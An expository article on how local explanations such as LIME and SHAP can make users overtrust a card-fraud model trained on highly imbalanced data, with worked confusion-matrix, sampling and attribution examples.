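# Can sensible-looking local explanations make users overtrust a model trained on imbalanced data?

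## Class imbalance, local explanations and trust

A dataset is imbalanced when one outcome is much rarer than the others, as fraud is among card payments. A model trained on such data can be right almost all the time and still fail on the rare outcome, which is usually the one its owners care about. Many of these models are too complex to read directly, so people who have to approve or work with them often look at local explanations. A local explanation describes why the model made one particular prediction, usually by listing features with weights. Someone who reads a few explained predictions may see mostly ordinary cases, find the reasons sensible, and conclude that the model works well even if it misses most of the rare cases it was built to find.

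### A fraud model with 99.82% accuracy

In a constructed example, a bank runs 100,000 card payments through a fraud model, and 200 of them are fraudulent. The model flags 100 payments as fraud, of which 60 are fraudulent and 40 are false alarms. It labels the remaining 99,900 payments legitimate, including the other 140 frauds.

| | Model: "fraud" | Model: "legitimate" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
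| Fraudulent payments | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Legitimate payments | 40 | 99,760 | 99,800 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Practitioners call this kind of table a confusion matrix. Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model labels correctly, is (60 + 99,760) / 100,000, or 99.82%. Recall, the share of frauds that the model catches, is 60 / 200, or 30%. Precision, the share of its fraud flags that are correct, is 60 / 100, or 60%.

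A rule that labels every payment legitimate catches no fraud, yet its accuracy is 99.8%. The model's accuracy is only 0.02 percentage points higher, a difference of 20 payments, because it catches 60 frauds but raises 40 false alarms. Accuracy gives missed frauds and false alarms the same weight, and easy legitimate payments far outnumber both.

If anything, the example understates how rare card fraud is. In the public card dataset from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), which covers two days of European payments in September 2013, 492 of 284,807 transactions are fraudulent, or 0.172%. Rates across the whole market are lower. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, about 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or 0.015%.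 For remote card payments, such as online purchases, the rate was 0.068%, so 100,000 of them would contain about 68 frauds, compared with 200 in the example.

Real models also perform better on the common outcome than on the rare one. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict frost events in Poland from weather data, using insurance records as evidence of past events. Frost made up about 1% of the data. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which has a maximum of 1. On the test data the network scored 1.00 for cases without frost and 0.51 for frost, even though they had trained it with a method meant to compensate for the imbalance. The bank's model would score 1.00 on legitimate payments and 0.40 on fraud.

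### What a local explanation contains

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more. The output is a short list of features with weights. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

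Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP. It starts from a base value, the model's average output over a set of reference cases (the background data). It then gives each feature a share of the difference between the base value and the model's output for the case being explained, so the base value and these contributions always add up to that output. LIME's weights need not add up in this way with its usual settings.

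For one of the bank's payments, €38 at a supermarket, a SHAP explanation might look like this (the numbers are again constructed):

| Feature | Contribution to the fraud score |
|---|---|
| Base value | −6.0 |
| Cardholder has used this shop before | −0.9 |
| Amount is close to the cardholder's usual | −0.6 |
| Purchase in the home country | −0.4 |
| Time of purchase, 22:40 | +0.1 |
| Score for this payment | −7.8 |

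A negative contribution lowers the fraud score and a positive one raises it. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fraud in after-hours business deposits, uses the same convention. The scores here are log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of fraud), so −6.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.25% and −7.8 to about 0.04%. The contributions are therefore also in log-odds, not percentage points, which is easy to forget when the bank's screen displays the final risk as a probability. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) combines the two scales in this way, with risk scores as probabilities and SHAP values on the model's raw scale. Other applications divide the probability itself into contributions, as *Graphlet-based Decentralized Finance Transaction Method Classification* (2026) does for blockchain transactions.

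Most people would find the supermarket list sensible, but they would see the same list if a thief had paid with a copied card at the same shop, for the same amount and at the same hour. LIME and SHAP work from the model and the features of the payment, and do not take into account whether the payment was really fraudulent.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it fits what a person expects, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model behaves near the case being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart, since either can occur without the other. Suppose the bank's model passes the supermarket payment because of the software version on the card terminal, a version with no fraud in the training data. An explanation that lists the familiar shop is then plausible but unfaithful.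 Listing the software version would be faithful but look absurd, which can show the bank that something is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince, whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot recognise faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and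 their results can vary between tasks and models, which is why the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, a good rating from users is evidence of little beyond plausibility. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five professionals with experience in banking audit and compliance each reviewed SHAP explanations of 20 flagged transactions and rated the explanations 4.3 out of 5 on average. The panel was small, but the choice of cases is a bigger limitation. Flagged transactions exclude every fraud that the system missed, so the panel could not have learned anything about recall from them.

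More faithful explanations would not by themselves solve the problem. The supermarket explanation may be perfectly faithful even though the model misses 140 of 200 frauds. Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly said that an explanation can accurately describe the model's behaviour around one case without accurately describing the model as a whole.

### Trust, overtrust and overreliance

Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. An analyst deciding whether to block a payment has to judge a single prediction, while a manager deciding whether to switch the system on has to judge how the model will do on payments that nobody has looked at yet.

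Overtrust means believing a model is more reliable than it is, and with imbalanced data one has to specify what it is reliable at. A manager who thinks the model labels more than 99% of payments correctly is right, but she overtrusts it badly if she also thinks it catches most fraud. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), a study of people who make predictions with a model's help, raises much the same concern about a model that is accurate 98% of the time and makes large errors in the other 2%. Such a model can be very dangerous when the stakes are high and people trust all its predictions by default.

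Overreliance is a behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in defining it as adopting a system's output when the output is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Trust is a state of mind that influences this behavior but does not determine it, since people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that some people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. An experiment that measures only trust therefore cannot substitute for one that measures overreliance, or vice versa.

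The bank can rely too much on the model even if no employee reviews its wrong labels and agrees with them. Suppose analysts review the 100 flagged payments and nobody reviews the 99,900 that the model passes. The bank then accepts 140 wrong labels, unreviewed, because the manager decided to deploy the model. Misjudging the whole model can therefore do more harm here than misjudging any one prediction.

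### Where the practice comes from

The idea of judging a model by reading several explained predictions comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed it partly because accuracy can mislead. Training and test data may both contain a clue that will be missing in real use. For example, they cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Real-world data may also differ from the data used to train and test the model. Finally, the measure developers compute may not be the one that matters to the product's users, a concern that applies well to fraud detection.

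Their main demonstration used a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by whether they are about Christianity or atheism. It scored 94% on held-out posts, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. On a new set of web pages, 819 for each topic, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the first classifier, even though the explanations gave a reason to prefer the second.

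This is a strong case for explained examples, but the defect was common. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, so a reader had a good chance of seeing it even in a short session. The bank's missed frauds are much rarer, at 140 payments in 100,000, or about one in 700.

Ribeiro and colleagues described explained examples as a complement to summary statistics such as accuracy. They argued that one explanation is not enough to judge a model, and that the cases should be chosen carefully because people will read only a limited number. Their procedure, submodular pick, selects cases that together cover many different important features, and they compared it with random selection. However, Vascotto and colleagues suggest that practitioners may apply LIME and SHAP without fully understanding them, sometimes to satisfy legal demands for transparency.

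### The claim in four steps

The suspected illusion depends on a series of steps, all of which must hold. No published experiment appears to test the whole series, so each step needs its own evidence.

1. The sample holds few or no minority cases. With 200 frauds in 100,000 payments, a small random sample will usually contain none. This fails if the sample is very large, or if someone deliberately puts frauds into it.

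2. The explanations in the sample look sensible. This fails if the model leans on strange features even for ordinary payments, as the newsgroup classifier did for ordinary posts. The user then has a reason for suspicion without seeing a single fraud.

3. The user generalises from these cases to the whole model. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), a case study with fraud experts, warns that an expert may wrongly assume that the behaviour in a local explanation applies beyond the one case. That is a warning from people who built such a tool, and they did not measure how often it happens. The step fails if users keep their conclusions to the kind of payment they have seen, or ask what the model does with fraud.

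4. The user's trust then exceeds the model's performance on the minority class. This fails if the user expects little to begin with. Someone who reads ten sensible explanations and guesses that the model catches a quarter of all fraud does not overtrust it, however much she likes the explanations. To find out, a researcher has to ask for an estimate of recall and compare it with the true 30%; a general question about trust will not do.

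Users can also overtrust a model without seeing any explanations. A manager who hears only that the model is 99.82% accurate may well assume that it catches nearly all fraud. To show that explanations cause overtrust, an experiment has to compare people who see predictions with explanations to people who see the same predictions without them.

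## What a random sample shows when failures are rare

Suppose someone draws n payments at random from everything the model scores, where p is the share of fraud and r is the model's recall. Each payment is legitimate with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are legitimate is (1 − p)ⁿ. Each is a missed fraud with probability p(1 − r), the share of fraud times the fraction of fraud the model misses, so the chance of drawing no missed fraud is (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

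At the bank, p is 0.002 and r is 0.30, so missed frauds make up 0.14% of payments. A random sample of 20 payments has a 96.1% chance (0.998²⁰) of containing no fraud and a 97.2% chance (0.9986²⁰) of containing no missed fraud. In about 95% of these samples, the reader sees only legitimate payments that the model correctly passed. She would need 495 cases for a 50% chance of drawing at least one missed fraud, and 2,139 for a 95% chance. At two minutes per explanation, 2,139 cases would take about 71 hours.

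These formulas treat the draws as independent. Drawing from exactly 100,000 payments without repeats lowers the 2,139 by only about 1%, but shortcuts in the sampling can matter more. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 75 million online card payments in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. They found more fraudulent transactions than fraudulent cards, since thieves sometimes use a card several times, and the number of frauds varied widely by day. If a bank picks a few cardholders and reads all their payments, the frauds cluster, and the chance of finding none is higher than the formula gives. A sample from a single day reflects that day's fraud rate, which may be unusually low.

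### Telling a weak model from a strong one

Suppose a manager does not know whether her model's recall is 30% or 90%. In 100,000 payments, the model would miss 140 frauds at 30% recall and 20 at 90%. A random sample of twenty cases would contain no missed fraud 97.2% of the time at 30% recall and 99.6% of the time at 90%. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.02. It measures how strong the evidence from a clean sample is for the higher recall, and a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way. If the manager initially thought the two recalls equally likely, a clean sample should raise her probability for the higher one from 50% to 50.6%.

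| Recall | Missed frauds per 100,000 payments | No missed fraud in 20 random payments | No miss in 5 known frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 96.1% | 0% |
| 30% | 140 | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 20 | 99.6% | 59.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Even if a rule labels every payment legitimate, a random sample of 20 cases will contain no missed fraud 96.1% of the time. The manager would need to see 1,918 random cases without a missed fraud before the evidence favoured 90% recall over 30% by a factor of ten.

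The figure of 1.02 overstates the evidence from most clean samples because it averages over all of them, including the few that contain a fraud the model caught. If the manager can see the true outcomes and all 20 payments are legitimate, as they usually will be, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because such a sample is equally probable whatever the model does with fraud.

Testing the model on known frauds distinguishes the two possibilities much faster. With five drawn at random, a model with 30% recall has about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of catching them all, while a model with 90% recall has a 59% chance. Five catches therefore favour the higher recall by a factor of 243. One miss still favours it by a factor of about 12, but two misses slightly favour the lower recall.

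### The rule of three

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how high the failure rate could be when a sample contains no failures. If failures occur at rate q, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to medical readers in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to keep it in mind whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero.

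Eypasch and colleagues gave the 3/n rule for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, Browne (2022) proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. This formula stays within about 1% of the exact value for samples of three or more. With 20 cases, 3/n gives 15%, Browne's formula gives 13.8%, and the exact calculation gives 13.9%.

Twenty predictions without an error are therefore consistent with an overall error rate of up to 13.9%. This bound doesn't limit how much fraud the model misses, because fraud makes up only 0.2% of payments. A model that misses every fraud and makes no other mistake has an error rate of 0.2%, far below the bound. The manager would need 1,497 cases without an error to rule out that model.

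For recall, n must be the number of frauds in the sample. If the model catches 14 frauds out of 14, the manager can claim a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. If the sample contains no fraud, n is zero and the rule gives no bound. To reach the same 80% from random payments, she would need 7,488 of them with no missed fraud. That many payments contain about 15 frauds on average, so both methods need roughly the same number of frauds.

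*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) instead recommends using whatever is already known about an event that could happen but has not yet appeared in the data. It warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when they are used in later decisions. If the bank planned for an error rate of 13.9%, it would expect 13,900 wrong labels in 100,000 payments, but its model makes 180.

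After a small random sample, a manager's estimate of recall should depend almost entirely on what she knew beforehand. If she considers every recall from 0% to 100% equally likely, her average estimate starts at 50%. Twenty random cases without a missed fraud should raise it to 50.3%. Five known frauds, all caught, should instead raise it to 86%. If she has seen only the random cases, any firm opinion she holds about recall must come from somewhere else, such as the vendor's test results or her experience with earlier models.

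### Real fraud rates

The public card dataset from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) has 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions, which makes it slightly more imbalanced than the bank's payments. A random sample of 20 transactions contains no fraud 96.6% of the time. A model with 30% recall would miss about 344 of the 492 frauds, and a reader would need to draw 2,476 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the missed frauds.

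OpenML, a machine-learning data repository that hosts the dataset, lists error rates that round to 0.00 for both a decision tree with a single split and a deeper tree. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement with the true labels beyond chance, are 0.45 and 0.79 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement. Someone reading random cases would find it very hard to tell the two models apart, because both are right almost every time.

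Across the whole market, fraud is even rarer. The EBA and ECB report a rate of 0.003% for in-person card payments, compared with 0.068% for remote ones. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud at about one in 10,000 payments of all kinds. The last column of the table assumes the bank's 30% recall throughout, because these sources do not report how much fraud the models caught.

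| Payments | Share fraudulent | No fraud in 20 random cases | Cases for a 95% chance of a missed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 0.2% | 96.1% | 2,139 |
| European card dataset, 2013 | 0.17% | 96.6% | 2,476 |
| Remote card payments, EEA, 2024 | 0.068% | 98.6% | about 6,300 |
| All card payments, EEA, 2024 | 0.015% | 99.7% | about 28,000 |
| All payments, Ireland, 2025 | 0.01% | 99.8% | about 43,000 |
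| Card payments in person, EEA, 2024 | 0.003% | 99.9% | about 140,000 |

### Missed frauds that nobody has recognised

The arithmetic so far holds only if a reader who draws a missed fraud can recognise it. The model has labelled it legitimate and the explanation gives reasons for that label, so she needs to know the true outcome, which may take time to emerge. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and the large majority within a week to ten days.

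If the bank knew about 30% of its missed frauds after one day, someone reading day-old payments would need about 7,100 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a missed fraud she could recognise. The number needed is probably higher, because the 30% covers all compromised cards, and the ones a model misses are likely to take longer to discover.

Some missed frauds are never discovered. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that fraud systems treat a payment as genuine by default after a certain number of days without a dispute. Suppose cardholders never notice 40 of the bank's 140 missed frauds. The bank then records 160 frauds, of which the model caught 60, so recall appears to be 37.5% instead of 30%. Sampling from the known frauds does not correct this error, although it still gives far more information about recall than sampling from all payments.

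### Milder imbalance and uneven failures

The argument weakens quickly as the minority class becomes more common. If the minority class makes up 1% of the data, roughly the share of frost in the Polish weather data, a random sample of 20 cases contains no minority cases 81.8% of the time. At 10%, this happens 12.2% of the time, and the average sample contains two minority cases.

With a 10% minority, a random sample of 20 cases contains no misses 23.4% of the time for a model with 30% recall and 81.8% of the time for a model with 90% recall. A sample without misses favors the better model by a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which is still modest evidence. But a sample of 42 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of the weaker model's misses, so someone who reads that many and knows the true outcomes will probably notice the problem. The sampling step of the suspected illusion therefore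 applies much better to fraud than to moderately imbalanced data.

A random sample can still miss failures when the minority makes up 10% of the data, if that minority consists of several classes. Suppose a model sorts cases into one common class and five rare ones, each with 2% of the data. A random sample of 20 cases has a 66.8% chance of missing any given rare class and only about a 0.3% chance of including all five. The reader will typically see one or two of the five and have no evidence about recall on the others.

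Failures can also be concentrated in one type of fraud. If all 140 of the bank's missed frauds were of the same type, the chance of drawing one from the whole stream would not change. The harder case is a model that does well on fraud overall but fails on an uncommon type. According to the EBA and ECB, manipulation of the cardholder into making the payment accounts for about 2% of remote card fraud by number and 9% by value. A model that missed all of these frauds and caught the rest would have a recall of about 98%.

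Five random frauds would contain no such case 90% of the time. A reader would need 149 random frauds for a 95% chance of seeing one, or about 220,000 payments if they were drawn from all remote card payments. Showing a few known frauds is a good test of overall recall, but finding a failure like this also requires selecting cases by type of fraud.

### Samples of alerts

A random sample of payments also differs from what fraud investigators normally see. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, security checks and fixed rules reject some payments before the model scores the rest. Investigators then call the cardholders in the riskiest cases to find out whether the payments were genuine. They have time for only a few alerts a day, and in the paper's experiments the limit was 100 cards. The checked payments do not represent the day's traffic, because the model selected them for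 high risk and they contain a different proportion of fraud.

Twenty random alerts from the bank would contain 12 frauds and 8 false alarms on average, but no missed frauds. Even if the bank checked all 100 alerts, it could estimate only precision, not recall. A model with 90% recall and the same precision would raise 300 alerts, 180 of them correct, and a random sample of 20 would still average 12 frauds and 8 false alarms.

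Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give an example in which investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones, so the system has caught 80%. If there had been 400 fraudulent cards that day, the same 40 would be only 10%. The investigators would have seen 40 frauds and 60 false alarms either way, and they could not have told the two cases apart at the time because the day's total becomes available only after several days.

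Investigators find some missed frauds because they typically check all the recent payments on a compromised card. A card with one flagged fraud may have two earlier ones that the model passed. But if the model never flags a payment on a card, investigators don't learn of fraud on it until the cardholder disputes a payment.

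## Why explanations of ordinary cases say little about rare ones

A random sample of 20 payments almost never contains a missed fraud. However, LIME and SHAP explain each payment by running the model on many altered versions of it, and some of these could be unusual enough to reveal how the model treats fraud. Whether they do depends on how each method creates the versions and how much weight it gives each one.

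### What LIME and SHAP compute

Ribeiro and colleagues define a LIME explanation of a case x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model, G is a family of simple models (usually linear ones), and g is one member of that family. The weight πₓ is larger for altered copies that resemble x more closely. L measures how badly g reproduces the model's outputs on the weighted copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. LIME picks the g with the lowest total. For linear explanations, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies z:

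L = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

In a table of payments, z′ records which features of the copy still match x. LIME takes the case, a function that returns the model's predictions, and training data from which to draw realistic values. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) explains that the feature weights LIME returns are the coefficients of g.

SHAP gives feature i the contribution

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

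F is the set of all features, and S is any subset of F that leaves out feature i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the case and the others take values from the background data. The last bracket is the change in that average when feature i also takes its value from the case. This change can depend on which features already have their case values, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be filled in. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

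*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways to fill in the other features. The calculations below use background values drawn without regard to the rest of the case, which is the main method in practice according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025).

Neither formula includes the true outcome. LIME's documentation lists training labels as an optional input, but they can affect only how the software divides numerical features into ranges.

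### A rare signal in a linear model

Suppose that in 0.1% of card payments, someone added the card to a new phone in the hour before the payment, and that this is a strong sign of fraud. Two linear models with independent features differ only in the weight they give this signal. The good model gives it a weight of 4 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of fraud by about 55, while the bad model gives it a weight of 0.

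Let x be 1 if a payment has the signal and 0 if it does not, so that its average, E[x], is 0.001. In a linear model where x has weight w, replacing the background values of x with the case's value changes the average output by w(x − E[x]). This change is the same regardless of which other features have already been replaced, so it is also the SHAP contribution, as Lundberg and Lee note. On an ordinary payment, the good model's contribution is 4 × (0 − 0.001), or −0.004, and the bad model's is 0. On a payment with the signal, the good model's contribution is 3.996 and the bad model's is still 0.

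For the €38 supermarket payment, which does not have the signal, the two explanations are:

| Feature | Good model | Bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −5.996 | −6.000 |
| Cardholder has used this shop before | −0.900 | −0.900 |
| Amount is close to the cardholder's usual | −0.600 | −0.600 |
| Purchase in the home country | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| Time of purchase, 22:40 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| Card not added to a new phone in the past hour | −0.004 | 0.000 |
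| Score for this payment | −7.800 | −7.800 |

On a chart where the bar for the familiar shop is 9 cm long, the good model's bar for the signal would be 0.4 mm long. The two columns look the same when rounded to one decimal place. If the payment had the signal, the new phone would be by far the longest bar in the good model's chart, but 98.0% of random samples of 20 payments contain none with the signal.

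Averaging over many payments doesn't help much. Analysts often rank features by the average size of their SHAP contributions. The average for the good model's signal is only 0.008, so it would rank near the bottom even though it is the model's strongest warning sign.

The problem shrinks quickly as the signal becomes more common:

| Payments with the signal | Contribution without the signal | Contribution with the signal | Chance that 20 random payments include one |
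|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.004 | +3.996 | 2.0% |
| 1% | −0.04 | +3.96 | 18.2% |
| 10% | −0.4 | +3.6 | 87.8% |

At 10%, the signal's absence matters as much for the supermarket payment as the fact that the purchase was in the home country. A reader could then see that the good model uses the signal, even if no payment in her sample had it.

### More complex models

A reader who knew that the model was linear could, in principle, recover the weight from an ordinary payment by dividing −0.004 by −0.001 to get 4. She would need to know how common the signal is, and the software would have to show enough decimals. In the linear case, then, the problem is that the weight is hard to see in the explanation. The problem is more fundamental when the model can follow different rules for different kinds of payment.

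Günther and colleagues study when an explanation narrows down what a model could be. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that would give the same prediction and explanation for the case. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone. A set is more complex if its models can fit random labels better. For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient (how fast the output changes with each feature) leave only one possibility. If the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, a SHAP explanation is not informative, but it becomes informative if she also knows that the tree is shallow.

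Both situations are realistic in fraud detection. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They call both models industry standards for systems that must respond quickly.

Whatever the model, SHAP's formula limits how much the explanation of an ordinary payment can show about a rare signal. The supermarket payment lacks the signal, and so do 99.9% of the background payments. For those, it makes no difference whether the feature's value comes from the case or the background. Only the other 0.1% can change the average, so the feature's contribution is 0.1% of the signal's average effect on those payments. If SHAP explains the probability of fraud, the contribution cannot be larger than 0.001 in either direction. A background sample as small as 100 random payments has a 90% chance of containing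 none with the signal, which would make the contribution exactly zero.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for SHAP and similar methods. For moderately rich classes of models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. The paper adds that running the model repeatedly can work better once the question is specific. For example, the bank could switch on the new-phone signal for the supermarket payment and run each model again. The good model's score would rise by 4, and the bad model's would stay the same. This test takes one extra prediction per model, but someone has to think of the signal first.

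These theorems describe what can go wrong when a user knows little about the model. Many real models behave more regularly than the theorems assume, but the theorems do rule out a general guarantee that an explanation of one payment applies to another. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) gives the example of a house-price model in which each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a typical, smaller house and $68,000 to the price of a larger, less common one. Someone who read only explanations of typical houses would learn the $17,000 figure, which is correct for those houses, and then wrongly apply it to larger ones.

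### LIME on the same payment

LIME handles the rare signal differently. By default, it makes 5,000 altered copies of a payment. It draws values for categorical features, such as yes or no, at their frequency in the training data, so about five copies will have the signal. With the default settings, even a copy that differs from the payment in every feature gets about 41% of the weight of an exact match.

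LIME then fits a weight for "no new phone", the supermarket payment's value. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that for numerical features and a wide neighbourhood, such a weight depends on how the model's average output changes when copies share the case's range of values. By the same reasoning, the weight for a yes/no feature is roughly the average output without the signal minus the average output with it. Unlike a SHAP contribution, this difference does not shrink as the signal becomes rarer.

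The weight for "no new phone" is still small in absolute terms, because LIME normally explains the predicted probability, which changes little when it is close to zero. For a copy that scores −7.8 without the signal, like the supermarket payment, adding the signal in the good model raises the probability of fraud from 0.04% to 2.2%. If all copies were like this, the weight would be about −0.02. If they all scored −6.0 without the signal, the probability would rise from 0.25% to 11.9%, and the weight would be about −0.12. In the bad model, the weight should be zero.

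Even −0.02 could be the largest weight in the list, since most features move a near-zero probability even less. LIME can therefore distinguish the two models on an ordinary payment, where a SHAP chart cannot. But LIME estimates the weight from about five copies, so the estimate is noisy. Suppose four of the copies would score −6.0 without the signal, and the fifth would score −2.0, as a large purchase abroad might. In the good model, the signal raises the fifth copy's probability to 88%, which changes the weight from −0.12 to −0.27. In the bad model, the fifth copy could produce a weight of about −0.02 for a signal the model ignores, the same weight as a real effect on low-risk copies.

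Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives features the model doesn't use a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, but that noise matters when so few copies have the signal. LIME also uses ridge regression, which pulls weights towards zero. They find that this has almost no effect with thousands of copies spread evenly over each feature's ranges, but with only five copies that have the signal, it would remove between a sixth and a third of the weight. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) also shows that changing one parameter can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

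A numerical signal is much harder to see. Suppose the warning sign is an extreme distance from the card's previous payment, again in 0.1% of cases. By default, LIME divides a numerical feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data, so the extreme distances make up only 0.4% of the top range. If the copies reproduce that share and otherwise score −6.0, the weight for a supermarket payment in the lowest range would be about −0.0002 instead of −0.12. The copies may not reproduce that share, because LIME draws values within each range from a truncated normal distribution. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that this distribution can be unsuitable for data with many extreme values, as in finance.

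The version of LIME that Ribeiro and colleagues describe alters a text only by deleting words, so its explanation cannot show how the model would react to a rare word that the text doesn't contain.

Even when LIME estimates the weights well, the bad model's fault appears as an omission from the explanation, which lists the familiar shop, the usual amount and the home country but not the new phone. To notice this, the reader has to know that the new phone should be listed, and she has no particular reason to look for it on an ordinary payment.

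### An explained missed fraud

Suppose the sample does contain a missed fraud. A thief adds a stolen card to a new phone and spends €38 at the cardholder's usual supermarket. The bad model scores the payment −7.8, and SHAP returns the same contributions as before, including 0.000 for the new phone. Every number is correct, and the model did pass the payment because of the familiar shop, the usual amount and the home country.

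SHAP has to return a list like this, because the base value and the contributions always add up to the model's score. If a missed fraud had a higher score, its list could include more worrying items, but it would still account for that score.

The good model might not catch this fraud, because the signal raises its score only to −3.8, a probability of 2.2%. But its explanation would show the new phone contributing +3.996, a warning that the bad model's explanation would not give. An analyst who saw it might call the cardholder even though the model had passed the payment.

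Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake by an image classifier. For a picture containing an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32% and "acoustic guitar" 24%. LIME highlighted the fretboard. They say that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even when its top prediction is wrong, because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably. That seems fair for a confusion between two kinds of guitar, which anyone can correct by looking at the picture, but an analyst has no such check on the supermarket payment.

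An explanation can faithfully describe a prediction that is wrong. Günther and colleagues give the extreme example of an "explanation" that only repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but gives the user no new information. The supermarket list is more informative because it shows which features led to the score. It becomes much more useful once the bank learns that the payment was fraudulent, because a developer can then see from the 0.000 next to the new phone that this warning sign had no effect on the score.

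### When ordinary cases do reveal a flaw

Explanations can also reveal that a model reached a right answer for a bad reason, which no list of correct predictions would show. The newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on "Posting" and other words from message headers. Of the training posts containing "Posting", 99% were in the atheism group, so the word predicted the group very well within that collection. The explanation of a single post exposed this problem, but the 94% test accuracy did not, because the held-out posts came from the same collection.

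Since 22% of the training posts contained "Posting", there is a 77% chance that at least one of six random posts contains it. Ribeiro and colleagues add that removing the headers would not have fixed the classifier, because it also picked out the names of prolific posters. Reading explanations can thus help diagnose problems in the dataset as well as the model.

A bank can learn about fraud from this kind of discovery even if it sees no fraudulent payments. If faithful explanations showed that the model passes most payments because of the card terminal's software version, the bank could infer that a thief using one of those terminals would probably get through too. A confusion matrix based on old data might not show this weakness if no thief had yet used those terminals.

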